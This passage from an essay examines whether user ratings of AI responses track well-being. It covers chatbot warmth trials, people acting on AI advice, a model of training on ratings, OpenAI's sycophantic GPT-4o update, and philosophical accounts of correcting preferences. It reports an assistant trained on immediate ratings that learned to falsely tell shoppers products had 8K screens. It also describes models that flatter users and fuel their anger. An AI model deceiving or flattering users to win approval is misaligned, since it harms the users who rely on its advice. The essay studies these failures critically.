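Each thumbs-up in that sample rated a single conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, that made it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions, from a cold, formal one to a very warm one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life.

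They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by about 0.19.

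Someone who compared the chatbots only on the first day would therefore have overestimated the advantage of warmth almost threefold. Even then, people liked moderate warmth best and were put off by the warmest version. They also never thought the warm versions were more helpful, with an average difference of only 0.2 points. As with the 500 people who compared three chatbots, users seem able to separate how appealing an AI is from how useful it is when asked about both.

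Attachment, by contrast, increased. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Yet they felt less understood by the AI as time went on. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, similar to the one Berridge found in rats. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot, so it may partly be ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

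A month of daily conversations with an AI brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional and social health. This is not a harm to happiness, and the conversations took only a modest amount of time. An objective-list theorist could make a stronger complaint, that people were growing attached to something that resembled friendship but lacked the mutual affection that makes friendship good. A desire theorist could make a related complaint about anyone who hoped for real companionship. But researchers asked the participants to come back every weekday, and people who choose an AI companion for themselves may get more out of it or find it harder to stop.

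Following advice is a more serious form of approval than giving a thumbs-up. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Even among people who had called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

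The well-being of the people who received advice dipped just after the conversation. By the follow-up, it was on average no different from that of the people who had talked about their hobbies, even though three-quarters of the first group had trusted the advice enough to act on it.

That doesn't make the advice bad. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful messages, though the model produced very few, and 20 minutes of good advice from a doctor might not raise anyone's well-being three weeks later either. The advice could also have helped in ways that a well-being survey wouldn't detect. A man who finally had his blood pressure checked has done something for his health, and probably for his own aims, even if he feels no happier. The researchers found no lasting harm of any of the three kinds, but the trial does show that people's willingness to act on advice is weak evidence that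 the advice will make them happier.

People's opinions of an AI adviser also depend on how long they have used it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots had information about the user. Repeated use had more effect than this information on how competent and useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. Ratings from the first and fifth days therefore partly measure different things.

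### What training on ratings adds

Developers use people's ratings to train AI systems, which makes highly rated kinds of response more common. When people rate bad responses highly, the harm can therefore extend beyond those responses. The effect on people's well-being depends on why they rated the responses highly.

Suppose that a person's rating of a response is the sum of how much it benefits her and how pleasing it is:

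rating = benefit + pleasingness

Pleasingness means everything other than benefit that raises a rating, such as flattery or a confident tone. If most raters like the same things, their ratings share this error. Suppose a man has wrongly accused his brother of lying. One response gently suggests that he apologise, with a benefit of 2 and a pleasingness of 0. Another assures him that he stood up for himself, with a benefit of −1 and a pleasingness of 4. These add up to ratings of 2 for the honest response and 3 for the flattering one, so training on his ratings would teach the system to flatter him.

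Over a large number of responses, we can work out how much benefit to expect from each extra point of rating. Let b be the standard deviation of benefit, p the standard deviation of pleasingness, and r the correlation between them. If both follow a bell curve, then:

extra benefit per rating point = (b² + r × b × p) ÷ (b² + p² + 2 × r × b × p)

The top of the fraction measures how much benefit and ratings vary together, and the bottom measures how much ratings vary. Suppose pleasingness varies twice as much as benefit, so that b is 1 and p is 2. If the two are uncorrelated, each extra rating point brings 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 points of benefit and 0.8 points of pleasingness. Choosing by ratings still helps people, though not very efficiently.

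Now suppose that more pleasing responses tend to be less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.6. The calculation becomes (1 − 1.2) ÷ (1 + 4 − 2.4), which is about −0.08. On average, each extra rating point now comes with about 1.08 more points of pleasingness and 0.08 fewer points of benefit.

The table shows the gain or loss in benefit, in standard deviations, when a developer generates several responses to the same question and keeps the highest-rated one.

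| Number of responses to choose from | Change in benefit, no correlation | Change in benefit, correlation of −0.6 | Change if the developer could choose by benefit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.07 | +0.56 |
| 10 | +0.69 | −0.19 | +1.54 |
| 100 | +1.12 | −0.31 | +2.51 |
| 1,000 | +1.45 | −0.40 | +3.24 |

If the correlation is negative enough, selecting more strongly for high ratings makes responses worse for people, even as the ratings rise. Training isn't exactly the same as picking the highest-rated of a thousand responses, but it pushes a system in the same direction. It can also push the system towards responses unlike any that people have rated, where a linear formula may no longer hold.

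Choosing by ratings reduces benefit only if the correlation is below −b ÷ p, which is −0.5 in this example. If benefit varies at least as much as pleasingness, no correlation is negative enough. Benefit probably does usually vary that much when someone asks for code, because code that runs is much more useful than code that doesn't. It is less likely to when someone asks about a quarrel and every response is fluent and sensible. As AI systems make fewer obvious mistakes, their responses may differ less in benefit, and then pleasingness will account for more of the difference in ratings.

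None of the studies estimated this correlation, but some hint at it. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues took from the forum, where the user was in the wrong, the more pleasing reply was less beneficial if making up was good for the user. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests that something similar may happen with factual questions. It compared models before and after training for warmth, on the same questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, and found that the training can make models less accurate and more likely to go along with the user's mistake. However, the participants in Kirk's trial found the warm versions of Llama as helpful as the cold ones.

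Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 conversations that AI models had written to tempt Claude into a disempowering response, such as telling a user what her values should be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 responses to each conversation, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger groups of them, as in the table above. The share of disempowering responses among its picks hardly changed.

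Selecting harder with the preference model never reduced the share of disempowering responses by much, so it didn't protect people. But the share didn't rise either, although users gave risky conversations more thumbs-up than average. This may be because Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour responses that were helpful, honest and harmless, not just ones users happen to like. The result applies to artificial conversations, and the AI that judged the responses was inconsistent, sometimes judging identical advice differently because one response had added "but you know best".

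The clearest example of raw approval changing a widely used system is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

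OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

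The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs-up ratings may not have been the only cause of the problem. OpenAI also didn't measure whether users were worse off. Its account is evidence of how ratings can change a model, but we need experiments like Cheng's to judge the effects on people.

Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This kind of test relies on overall figures, such as the share of thumbs-up, which can hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Suppose that how much a response benefits users and how much it pleases them are uncorrelated in 90% of conversations, but have a correlation of −0.6 in the other 10%, which are about personal problems. Choosing the best-rated of ten responses would make the advice on personal problems worse but still raise the average benefit across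 all conversations by 0.60. Even a developer who could measure benefit perfectly would miss the harm if they looked only at that average.

OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those it relied on for the launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by the Sunday that something was wrong, so users' reactions, which had helped cause the problem, also helped expose it.

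## Can mistaken ratings be corrected?

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot the first chapter of her novel. It replies that the chapter is gripping and ready for publishers, and she rates the reply 5 out of 5. A second chatbot replies, correctly, that the opening is slow and that most publishers would give up after three pages. She rates that reply 2 out of 5.

She may still have scored both replies sensibly. If she writes for pleasure, has no plans to publish and wanted encouragement after a hard week, the first reply gave it to her. But if she hopes to be published and gave the first reply a 5 because she believed its flattery, she would presumably want us to correct her scores. We can't tell which is the case from a 5 and a 2.

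An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good might think the 5 is too high either way, because the reply leaves the rater with a false belief about her own work. But encouragement might still do her more good than an accurate opinion she has no use for. Anyone who wants to correct her scores by her own standards first has to find out what those standards are.

### Any values can explain any ratings

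Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by what she values, which they call a reward function (R), and by her way of turning those values into behaviour, which they call a planner (p). The planner includes all her skills, biases and blind spots. Her ratings are what we get when the planner acts on her values:

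p(R) = ratings

An observer sees only the ratings and has to work out both the person's values, R, and the planner, p, that turns those values into ratings. According to the theorem, for any ratings and any values, some planner would produce those ratings from those values. The proof is that a planner could produce the same ratings whatever the person values. The ratings therefore can't rule out any set of values.

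The table gives some explanations of the novelist's scores.

| What she values | How she turns her values into scores |
|---|---|
| Comfort | She judges correctly which reply is more comforting |
| An accurate opinion of her chapter | She mistakes praise for accuracy |
| An accurate opinion of her chapter | She judges correctly, then gives high scores to what she doesn't want |
| Nothing at all | She gives the first reply 5 and the second 2, whatever she values |
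| Giving exactly these two scores | She does it perfectly |

The last three are absurd, but they fit her scores exactly as well as the first two. Collecting more scores wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

An adviser who knows this little has no safe option either. Suppose comfort and frankness could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the woman, and the adviser has to offer one of them. If he offers comfort and she wanted frankness, she could end up 2 points worse off than if he had been frank, and the same is true the other way round. He can reduce the worst expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, in general, whatever the adviser does, the person could have values that make the expected loss at least half the loss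 from the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the right explanation of the ratings by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the ratings, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of them. The explanation on which the woman values nothing is little more than that description. The one on which she mistakes praise for accuracy is longer, because it has to specify which kinds of praise fool her, and how badly. Simplicity also can't distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite, because it takes only a few extra symbols to turn "she wants comfort and scores well" into "she wants the reverse of comfort and scores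 backwards".

This second result is less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in an odd enough language the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that sensible explanations are long.

People regularly recognise each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. If the woman sends her chapter to thirty publishers and cries when they turn it down, her friends will conclude that she wanted to publish it. They assume that people who cry over an outcome usually wanted a different one. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that people must share some of them, because they couldn't have learned them from observation alone. Hausman's platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, serve the same purpose. Preference models also rely on such an assumption,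 that raters' errors are random, though Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong.

We could ask the woman whether she wanted encouragement or an honest opinion. Her answer would help, but it is also behaviour and could itself be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions. And someone who has just enjoyed being praised may not want to admit that she didn't care whether the praise was true.

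### Leaving out confused choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way of correcting choices that needs only fairly modest assumptions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and then criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options a person chooses between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day or the layout of a menu. If under all conditions she never picks B when she could have A, they count A as better for her. If her choice varies with the conditions, they leave open which option is better. They then reduce the number of these unresolved cases by discarding choices she made when something impaired her ability to take in information or act on it.

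One of their examples is American visitors to Britain, who sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they want to be hit. We ignore that action and consider how they cross when they have noticed the traffic.

We could treat ratings in the same way. Suppose the novelist compares the two replies on six occasions and prefers the flattering one four times. On three of those four occasions, we ask her a question and learn that she wrongly thinks the chatbot compared her chapter with recent bestsellers. If we leave those three out, she has preferred the flattering reply once and the frank one twice. The majority has changed, but she still isn't consistent, so Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no answer. Going with the majority would be arbitrary, because we could reverse it by having her compare the replies more often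 on evenings when she is tired.

The method works best when researchers can detect confusion without first deciding what is good for the person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, mentions factual questions that test whether people have understood a choice, and eye-tracking data that show whether they looked at all the options. AI developers could test raters both ways. But Bernheim and Rangel count only errors about what the options are as mistakes. If the woman understands both replies perfectly and still prefers flattery, their definition provides no grounds for correcting her.

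Infante and colleagues doubt that people have a consistent set of preferences beneath their confusion. They cite an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash. Yet the median value was $7.12 for the students who already had a mug and $3.12 for the others, apparently because losing a mug feels worse than failing to get one. That seems a poor reason to value a mug twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and telling the students more about mugs probably wouldn't settle it, since they already knew what a mug was.

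Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is identical to Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more to him, he can follow the inclination he shares with Joe and take whatever is at the front. His choice would then change when the staff rearrange the counter, even though he had made no error for an economist to correct.

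Infante and colleagues think economists who expect otherwise are picturing a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of ordinary psychology. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies may sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers who can't follow the tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. We can rank those options by price without knowing how the customer perceives them. Cake and fruit have no such ranking. An objective-list theorist might rank them by health, which is on some lists, but pleasure is on most lists, so she would still have to decide how to weigh health against pleasure.

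In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions several of these criticisms, including the charge that corrected preferences have no psychological basis. *The Econ within or the Econ above* answers that we don't need an inner agent if we ask only whether a person's preferences fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them. Fumagalli adds that inconsistent answers can still narrow down how much a person values something. If she valued a mug at $3.12 one day and $7.12 another, an economist couldn't say exactly what it is worth to her, but could still advise her not to pay $10.

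People sometimes correct themselves when they notice their preferences are inconsistent. The statistician Leonard Savage did so with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 (Gamble 1) to a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and an 89% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 2). In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3). Many people answer as he did. Savage then pictured each gamble as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

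| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage decided that they shouldn't affect either choice. On the first eleven tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and switched to Gamble 3.

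This kind of correction is attractive because nobody had to tell Savage what was good for him. But he could have become just as consistent by switching to Gamble 2, and Infante and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't determine which pair of answers is better. The correction a person accepts may also depend on which argument she hears. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on the same puzzle in which some participants changed their minds after researchers argued for one of the answers.

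### Correction by information

If the novelist's scores might rest on a false belief, we could tell her the truth and ask her to score the replies again. Several philosophers have built theories of well-being on this idea. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly reflected on the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. James Griffin (1986) held that well-being is the fulfilment of informed desires, which people form by appreciating what the things they want are really like. Loeb (1995) gives two examples of how information can improve a desire. In one, he wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In the other, he would be less keen to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard if he found out that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

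What a fully informed person wants for herself might not suit someone who knows less. She would not want to read an encyclopedia, for example, because she would already know what is in it. Railton therefore suggested that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Philosophers call this imaginary, better-informed self an ideal adviser. The novelist's ideal adviser would know how publishers would react to her chapter, how each chatbot's reply would affect her writing, and how she would feel about it all in five years. If the adviser would want her to prefer the frank reply, her scores were mistaken.

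Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. The adviser has to compare all the lives the person could lead, which means knowing what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. A nun who has vividly experienced life as a film star no longer knows what it is like to be a nun who has never considered anything else. Experiencing the lives one after another doesn't help, because each would affect how the next felt.

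Murphy (1999) quotes a further objection from Sobel, that the theory removes our limits, which are a large part of what makes us able to value things as we do. The novelist wants to know how her own story ends, and is excited when a sentence comes right. An adviser who vividly remembered every novel ever written might find her book tedious and see little point in her finishing it, but it isn't obvious that the adviser would be right.

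Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, grants that the idea has strong appeal, because we often feel that we could choose well if we had a bird's-eye view of our possible lives. But Rosati doubts that a person would have to accept the judgments of someone with that view, who might be very unlike her. Loeb similarly asks why the motives of an adviser so different from the person should have any bearing on what is good for her.

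Fumagalli rejects the version of the theory that requires full information as "extreme" and untenable. He defends a version that counts the preferences people can actually form when they have accurate information about their options and have thought about them carefully, as long as those preferences are reasonably consistent. How much information they need depends on the person and the choice. The novelist would need to know roughly what publishers look for, but not what it is like to be a nun.

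This avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because the informed novelist is recognisably the same woman after an afternoon's reading. Researchers could also try it. But deciding which information counts becomes harder. If we include everything that would change her mind, we will include facts that change it for bad reasons. For example, a man who vividly pictures what a surgeon does to a hip may refuse an operation that would let him walk again. If we include only facts that would lead her to a better choice, we must already know which choice is better.

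Fumagalli's main argument for these conditions is that people tend to do better when their preferences are well informed and consistent. Ill-informed preferences can prevent people from achieving their own goals, and someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by paying for each swap. That is a good reason to trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones. But a critic such as Hausman could accept this and say that informed preferences are just better evidence of a good that doesn't depend on them. *Against Utilitarianism*, an online post about Sobel's paper, quotes the observation that philosophers who appeal to idealised responses usually think these responses make things good, and don't merely track what is good anyway. Accurate information clearly helps responses track an independent good, but it is harder to explain why information should matter if the responses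 themselves make things good.

Fumagalli also mentions a dilemma from Sarch about what "full information" includes. If it includes the truth about what well-being is, the theory is uninformative, because the adviser would need some other theory to learn that truth. If it doesn't, an objective-list theorist would say that the adviser could know every ordinary fact and still want the wrong things for the person.

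The grass counter illustrates the same difficulty. In Parfit's version, he already knows that he could make great progress in mathematics, so reminding him won't change his preference. If he spent a year working on problems with good colleagues, he might come to love mathematics, or he might go back to counting grass, understanding exactly what he was giving up. In the second case, his preference would be as informed as a real person's ever is. Fumagalli's theory would then imply that counting grass is better for him, while an objective-list theorist would conclude that information had failed to correct him. But if most people came to prefer mathematics after such a year, she might still treat that as some evidence that it is worth doing.

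Information should work better on the novelist. Suppose we show her what three publishers thought of her chapter, and she lowers her rating of the flattering reply from 5 to 1. The natural conclusion is that she cared about accuracy and the chatbot fooled her, but she may instead have cared only about comfort, which we have just ruined, since praise is much less comforting when you know it is false. Her first score would then have been right at the time. To distinguish these explanations, we could ask her before she reads any replies whether she would want to know if the praise was unfounded. That again assumes that her answer beforehand is more trustworthy than her score, but in this case the assumption seems reasonable.

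### Correction by hindsight

A person can also learn the facts by living through the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems become more helpful when trained on hindsight ratings, which raters give after seeing the results of the system's advice.

Their main experiment involved a shopping assistant. The user sees three products, such as televisions, and has a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. The assistant can see all the products' features, but the user can't, so she has to ask. She then buys one of the products or nothing. Liang and colleagues scored the result, which they called true utility, as follows:

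- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement
- the lowest price of any product that meets it ÷ the price she paid, if she buys one that does

If two of the televisions have 8K screens and cost $2,000 and $2,500, she scores 1 for buying the first and 0.8 for buying the second. If she buys the third television, which doesn't have an 8K screen, she scores −1.

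During training, a large language model played the user in place of real people, comparing pairs of conversations and picking the one with the better service. When it chose immediately after the conversations, the assistant's satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the assistant had learned to tell users that two of the televisions had 8K screens when neither did. The simulated user believed this, expected to be happy with the purchase and rated the service accordingly.

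Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the ratings. After the simulated user chose a product, a model simulated what happened next, such as the user discovering that the screen wasn't 8K, and the ratings came after that. With this change, ratings and true utility rose together, and the assistant told users when none of the products met their requirement.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. In ordinary training, a rater has to predict how a purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. If the simulation wrongly shows an 8K screen in 5% of cases, the ratings will be less accurate, but the assistant still gains nothing by lying, because what it says about the television doesn't affect what the simulation shows.

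Parfit thought we need to compare how glad a person would be after each option. Simulation also allows something close to this comparison, because the simulated user could see how things turned out with both services, while a real shopper would see only one.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to find out how real users would fare. Each received a shopping task and a requirement, and used an assistant that had learned either from immediate ratings or from ratings given after simulated outcomes. After deciding what to buy, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also keep or return the product, which provided a measure of regret.

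| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings of the two assistants hardly differ, so a company choosing between them on that basis would have little reason to prefer the honest one. Yet people who used the other assistant would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Once they learned the outcome, their ratings fell by more than a point, while ratings of the honest assistant stayed about the same.

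Liang and colleagues found that higher immediate ratings went with higher utility among people who used the honest assistant, but they found no significant correlation among those who used the other one. We would expect this if training on immediate ratings teaches an assistant to describe bad purchases as favorably as good ones. The result suggests that a rating can be decent evidence until developers train a system to raise it.

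The benefits extended a little beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. They also tested the shopping assistants' general honesty. On one set of tests for false statements, the average score was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes. A measure of sycophancy also improved slightly.

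True utility in these experiments meant meeting the user's own requirements at a low price. A desire theorist can accept that measure, and so can anyone who thinks people who want and pay for an 8K television should get one. It is closer to the energy tariff example than to the cake and fruit example. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether hindsight makes people better judges of objective goods. If a man would be better off spending the money on a trip to see his brother, none of these measures would have detected it. In the study with people, the researchers assigned the requirements, and participants didn't have to use the television afterwards.

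The outcome of a purchase is also unusually easy to report. To give the novelist hindsight, a simulation would have to predict whether she revises the chapter, whether a publisher accepts it and how rejections affect her confidence. Someone would then have to decide which of these events to show the rater, who would favour the flattery if the simulation ended with her cheerful mood that evening but the frank reply if it ended with thirty rejection letters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. But even with a better simulation, someone would still have to choose which outcomes matter, and that choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

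Real hindsight also misses any mistake that people never discover, such as the conspiracy theories that some of Claude's users went on believing.

### When the experience changes the rater

When we rely on hindsight, we also assume that the person looking back is a better-informed version of the person who chose. But the experience may have changed what she cares about. If so, her later approval may show only that she has come to like what she got.

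Elizabeth Harman examined reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" in a 2009 paper. In one of her cases, a teenager is thinking of having a baby now. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Yet it could still be true that she should have waited until she was older and could give a child a better start. She would then have had a different child and been just as glad. Her later gladness is reasonable because it comes from her love for the child she has, but for the same reason it is very little evidence about when she should have become a mother.

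Preferences can also change in the opposite way. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who is considering marriage and knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. We can compare his hindsight ratings with those of Harman's teenager. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

| | Rating of the life chosen | Rating of the life not chosen |
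|---|---|---|
| Teenager who has a baby now | 9 | 5 |
| The same teenager if she waits | 9 | 5 |
| Man who marries | 4 | 7 |
| The same man if he stays single | 4 | 7 |

The teenager will approve of whatever she does, and the man will regret whatever he does, so neither person's ratings show which life is better. But a researcher normally sees only one row. A researcher who interviewed the man after his wedding would probably conclude that he should have stayed single.

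L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of life's largest choices have this feature. Paul imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already done it say that they love it, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand what it is like until you try. You don't know whether to trust them, because becoming a vampire may have given them tastes you would now find appalling. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they couldn't have learned any other way and can change what they care about most.

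This is a problem for Mill's test, because the experience that qualifies people to judge may also make them favour one side. Someone who has learned Greek may love Greek poetry because she can now see how good it is, or because years of study have shaped her to love it. Both may be true, and we can't tell from her enthusiasm which explanation is right.

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) describes a more drastic change. A man loves his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately make him lose interest in all of them. He will want only casual sex, religious sermons, mindless work and television, and since these are easy to get, he will satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime. If we ask him afterwards, he will say he is delighted that he took it.

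A desire theorist who simply adds up satisfied desires has to say that the pill is good for him, as Heathwood said about the billionaire's offer. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World* gives a less extreme example. Faith can become an astronaut, or she can take a pill and become a pilot. Either way, she will spend a long future doing exactly what she wants at the time, so the two lives get the same score if all else is equal. The paper contrasts adding up satisfied desires with a view that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, on which a person's good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all his options. On Sidgwick's view, the man's present love for his wife counts against the pill, and the tastes he would acquire by taking it don't count in its favour.

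That gives a more plausible answer about the pill. But if present desires always settle the matter, people can never be wrong to refuse an experience that would improve their tastes. A shy man who foresees that he will one day treasure his friends, but doesn't care about that now, would be right to stay at home. An objective-list theorist can treat the two men differently because the shy man gains friendships while the man who takes the pill loses his friends and his marriage, however pleased each is with the result. But she is then relying on the list, not the ratings, so she can't also cite the men's approval as evidence that the list is correct.

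Researchers may sometimes be able to tell whether people have learned that something is better or their tastes have just changed. They could randomly assign people to one of two options, wait a year and ask everyone to rate both. If each group prefers the option it was given, people may simply have grown attached to what they have. If both groups prefer option A, attachment can't be the whole explanation, because the people with option B prefer A despite any attachment to B. The two groups could still share an error. Researchers also can't randomly assign marriages or babies, but they can randomly assign chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month.

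The people who want high ratings for an AI system may also control the experience that changes the rater. Liang and colleagues defined utility by preferences that stay the same throughout, which is sensible for someone buying a television. Over a longer period, a system could earn better hindsight ratings either by serving its users or by changing what they want. If a chatbot praises every chapter for a year, the novelist may stop caring what publishers think and write mainly for the chatbot's approval. She could then look back on the first chapter, knowing it was never ready to publish, and still give the flattering reply a 5.

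One possible safeguard is to trust a person's later approval only if she would have agreed to the change beforehand, knowing what it involved. Someone who starts piano lessons usually hopes to learn to enjoy Bach, so we can trust her later enjoyment. The novelist would probably have refused to become dependent on a chatbot's praise. But the safeguard is too strict for people whose earlier preferences were faulty. Someone who had adapted to having few options might have refused a change that she was later right to welcome.

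## What should be done when ratings and other signs of well-being disagree?

Suppose an accountant plans to resign tomorrow and set up as a garden designer. She has two children, three months' savings and one customer, her cousin. She asks an adviser, who could be a friend, a careers counsellor or an AI system, to tell her she is doing the right thing. The adviser thinks resigning now would be a mistake.

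The person seeking advice would probably rate the adviser 5 out of 5 for reassuring her, and perhaps 2 for being candid. A rating made in hindsight would be more informative, but she is deciding tonight, and in a year she may have come to like whatever she chose. So the adviser needs other evidence of what would be good for her, and has to decide how much weight to give it relative to what she wants to hear.

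### What else can researchers measure?

Following Sen's capability approach, researchers can ask what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. *Estimating cost-effectiveness in public health* explains that this approach would judge a health programme by people's freedom to pursue better health, not just by how healthy they are. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play.

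ICECAP-A, a much shorter list for surveys, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Adults pick one of four levels for each. A version for people over 65, ICECAP-O, covers attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. People who pick its top level for attachment say they can have all the love and friendship they want.

Flourishing scales cover similar topics. The PERMA Profiler, for example, has questions about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Researchers can also follow up with people. Six months later, they could ask the accountant whether she regrets her decision, test whether she can design a garden to a professional standard, and find out how she and her children are doing.

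These measures include much that a score for one conversation leaves out. But they rely mostly on people's reports about themselves, which can contain some of the same mistakes as ratings. A lonely man who has stopped hoping for company may say he can have all the friendship he wants. A test of skill or a count of paying customers avoids this problem but covers only a small part of a life.

### Who decides how much each item counts?

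Resigning would probably make the accountant's life less stable but give her more autonomy. We can't tell whether she would be better off until someone decides how much stability is worth compared with autonomy. Economists call this the index problem, and it wouldn't arise if resigning improved her life in every respect.

Nussbaum avoids part of this problem by setting a minimum for each capability. A society that leaves people below any minimum has failed them, even if it gives them plenty of the other capabilities. But someone has to decide where the minimums are, and the accountant would probably be above them whether she resigned or not.

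Researchers often take the weights from people's own verdicts, and the result depends on which verdicts they use. The standard weights for ICECAP-O come from experiments in which people made choices about imagined states. In *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020) used a survey of 516 British people aged 70 and over to estimate a second set, based on how much lower people rated their lives when they lacked each capability. Both sets give 1 to someone with full capabilities and 0 to someone with none.

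The table shows the score of a person at the second-lowest level for one item and the top level for the other four.

| Item at the second-lowest level | Score with weights from choices | Score with weights from life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.952 | 0.815 |
| Role | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Control | 0.898 | 0.791 |
| Security | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| Attachment | 0.880 | 0.868 |

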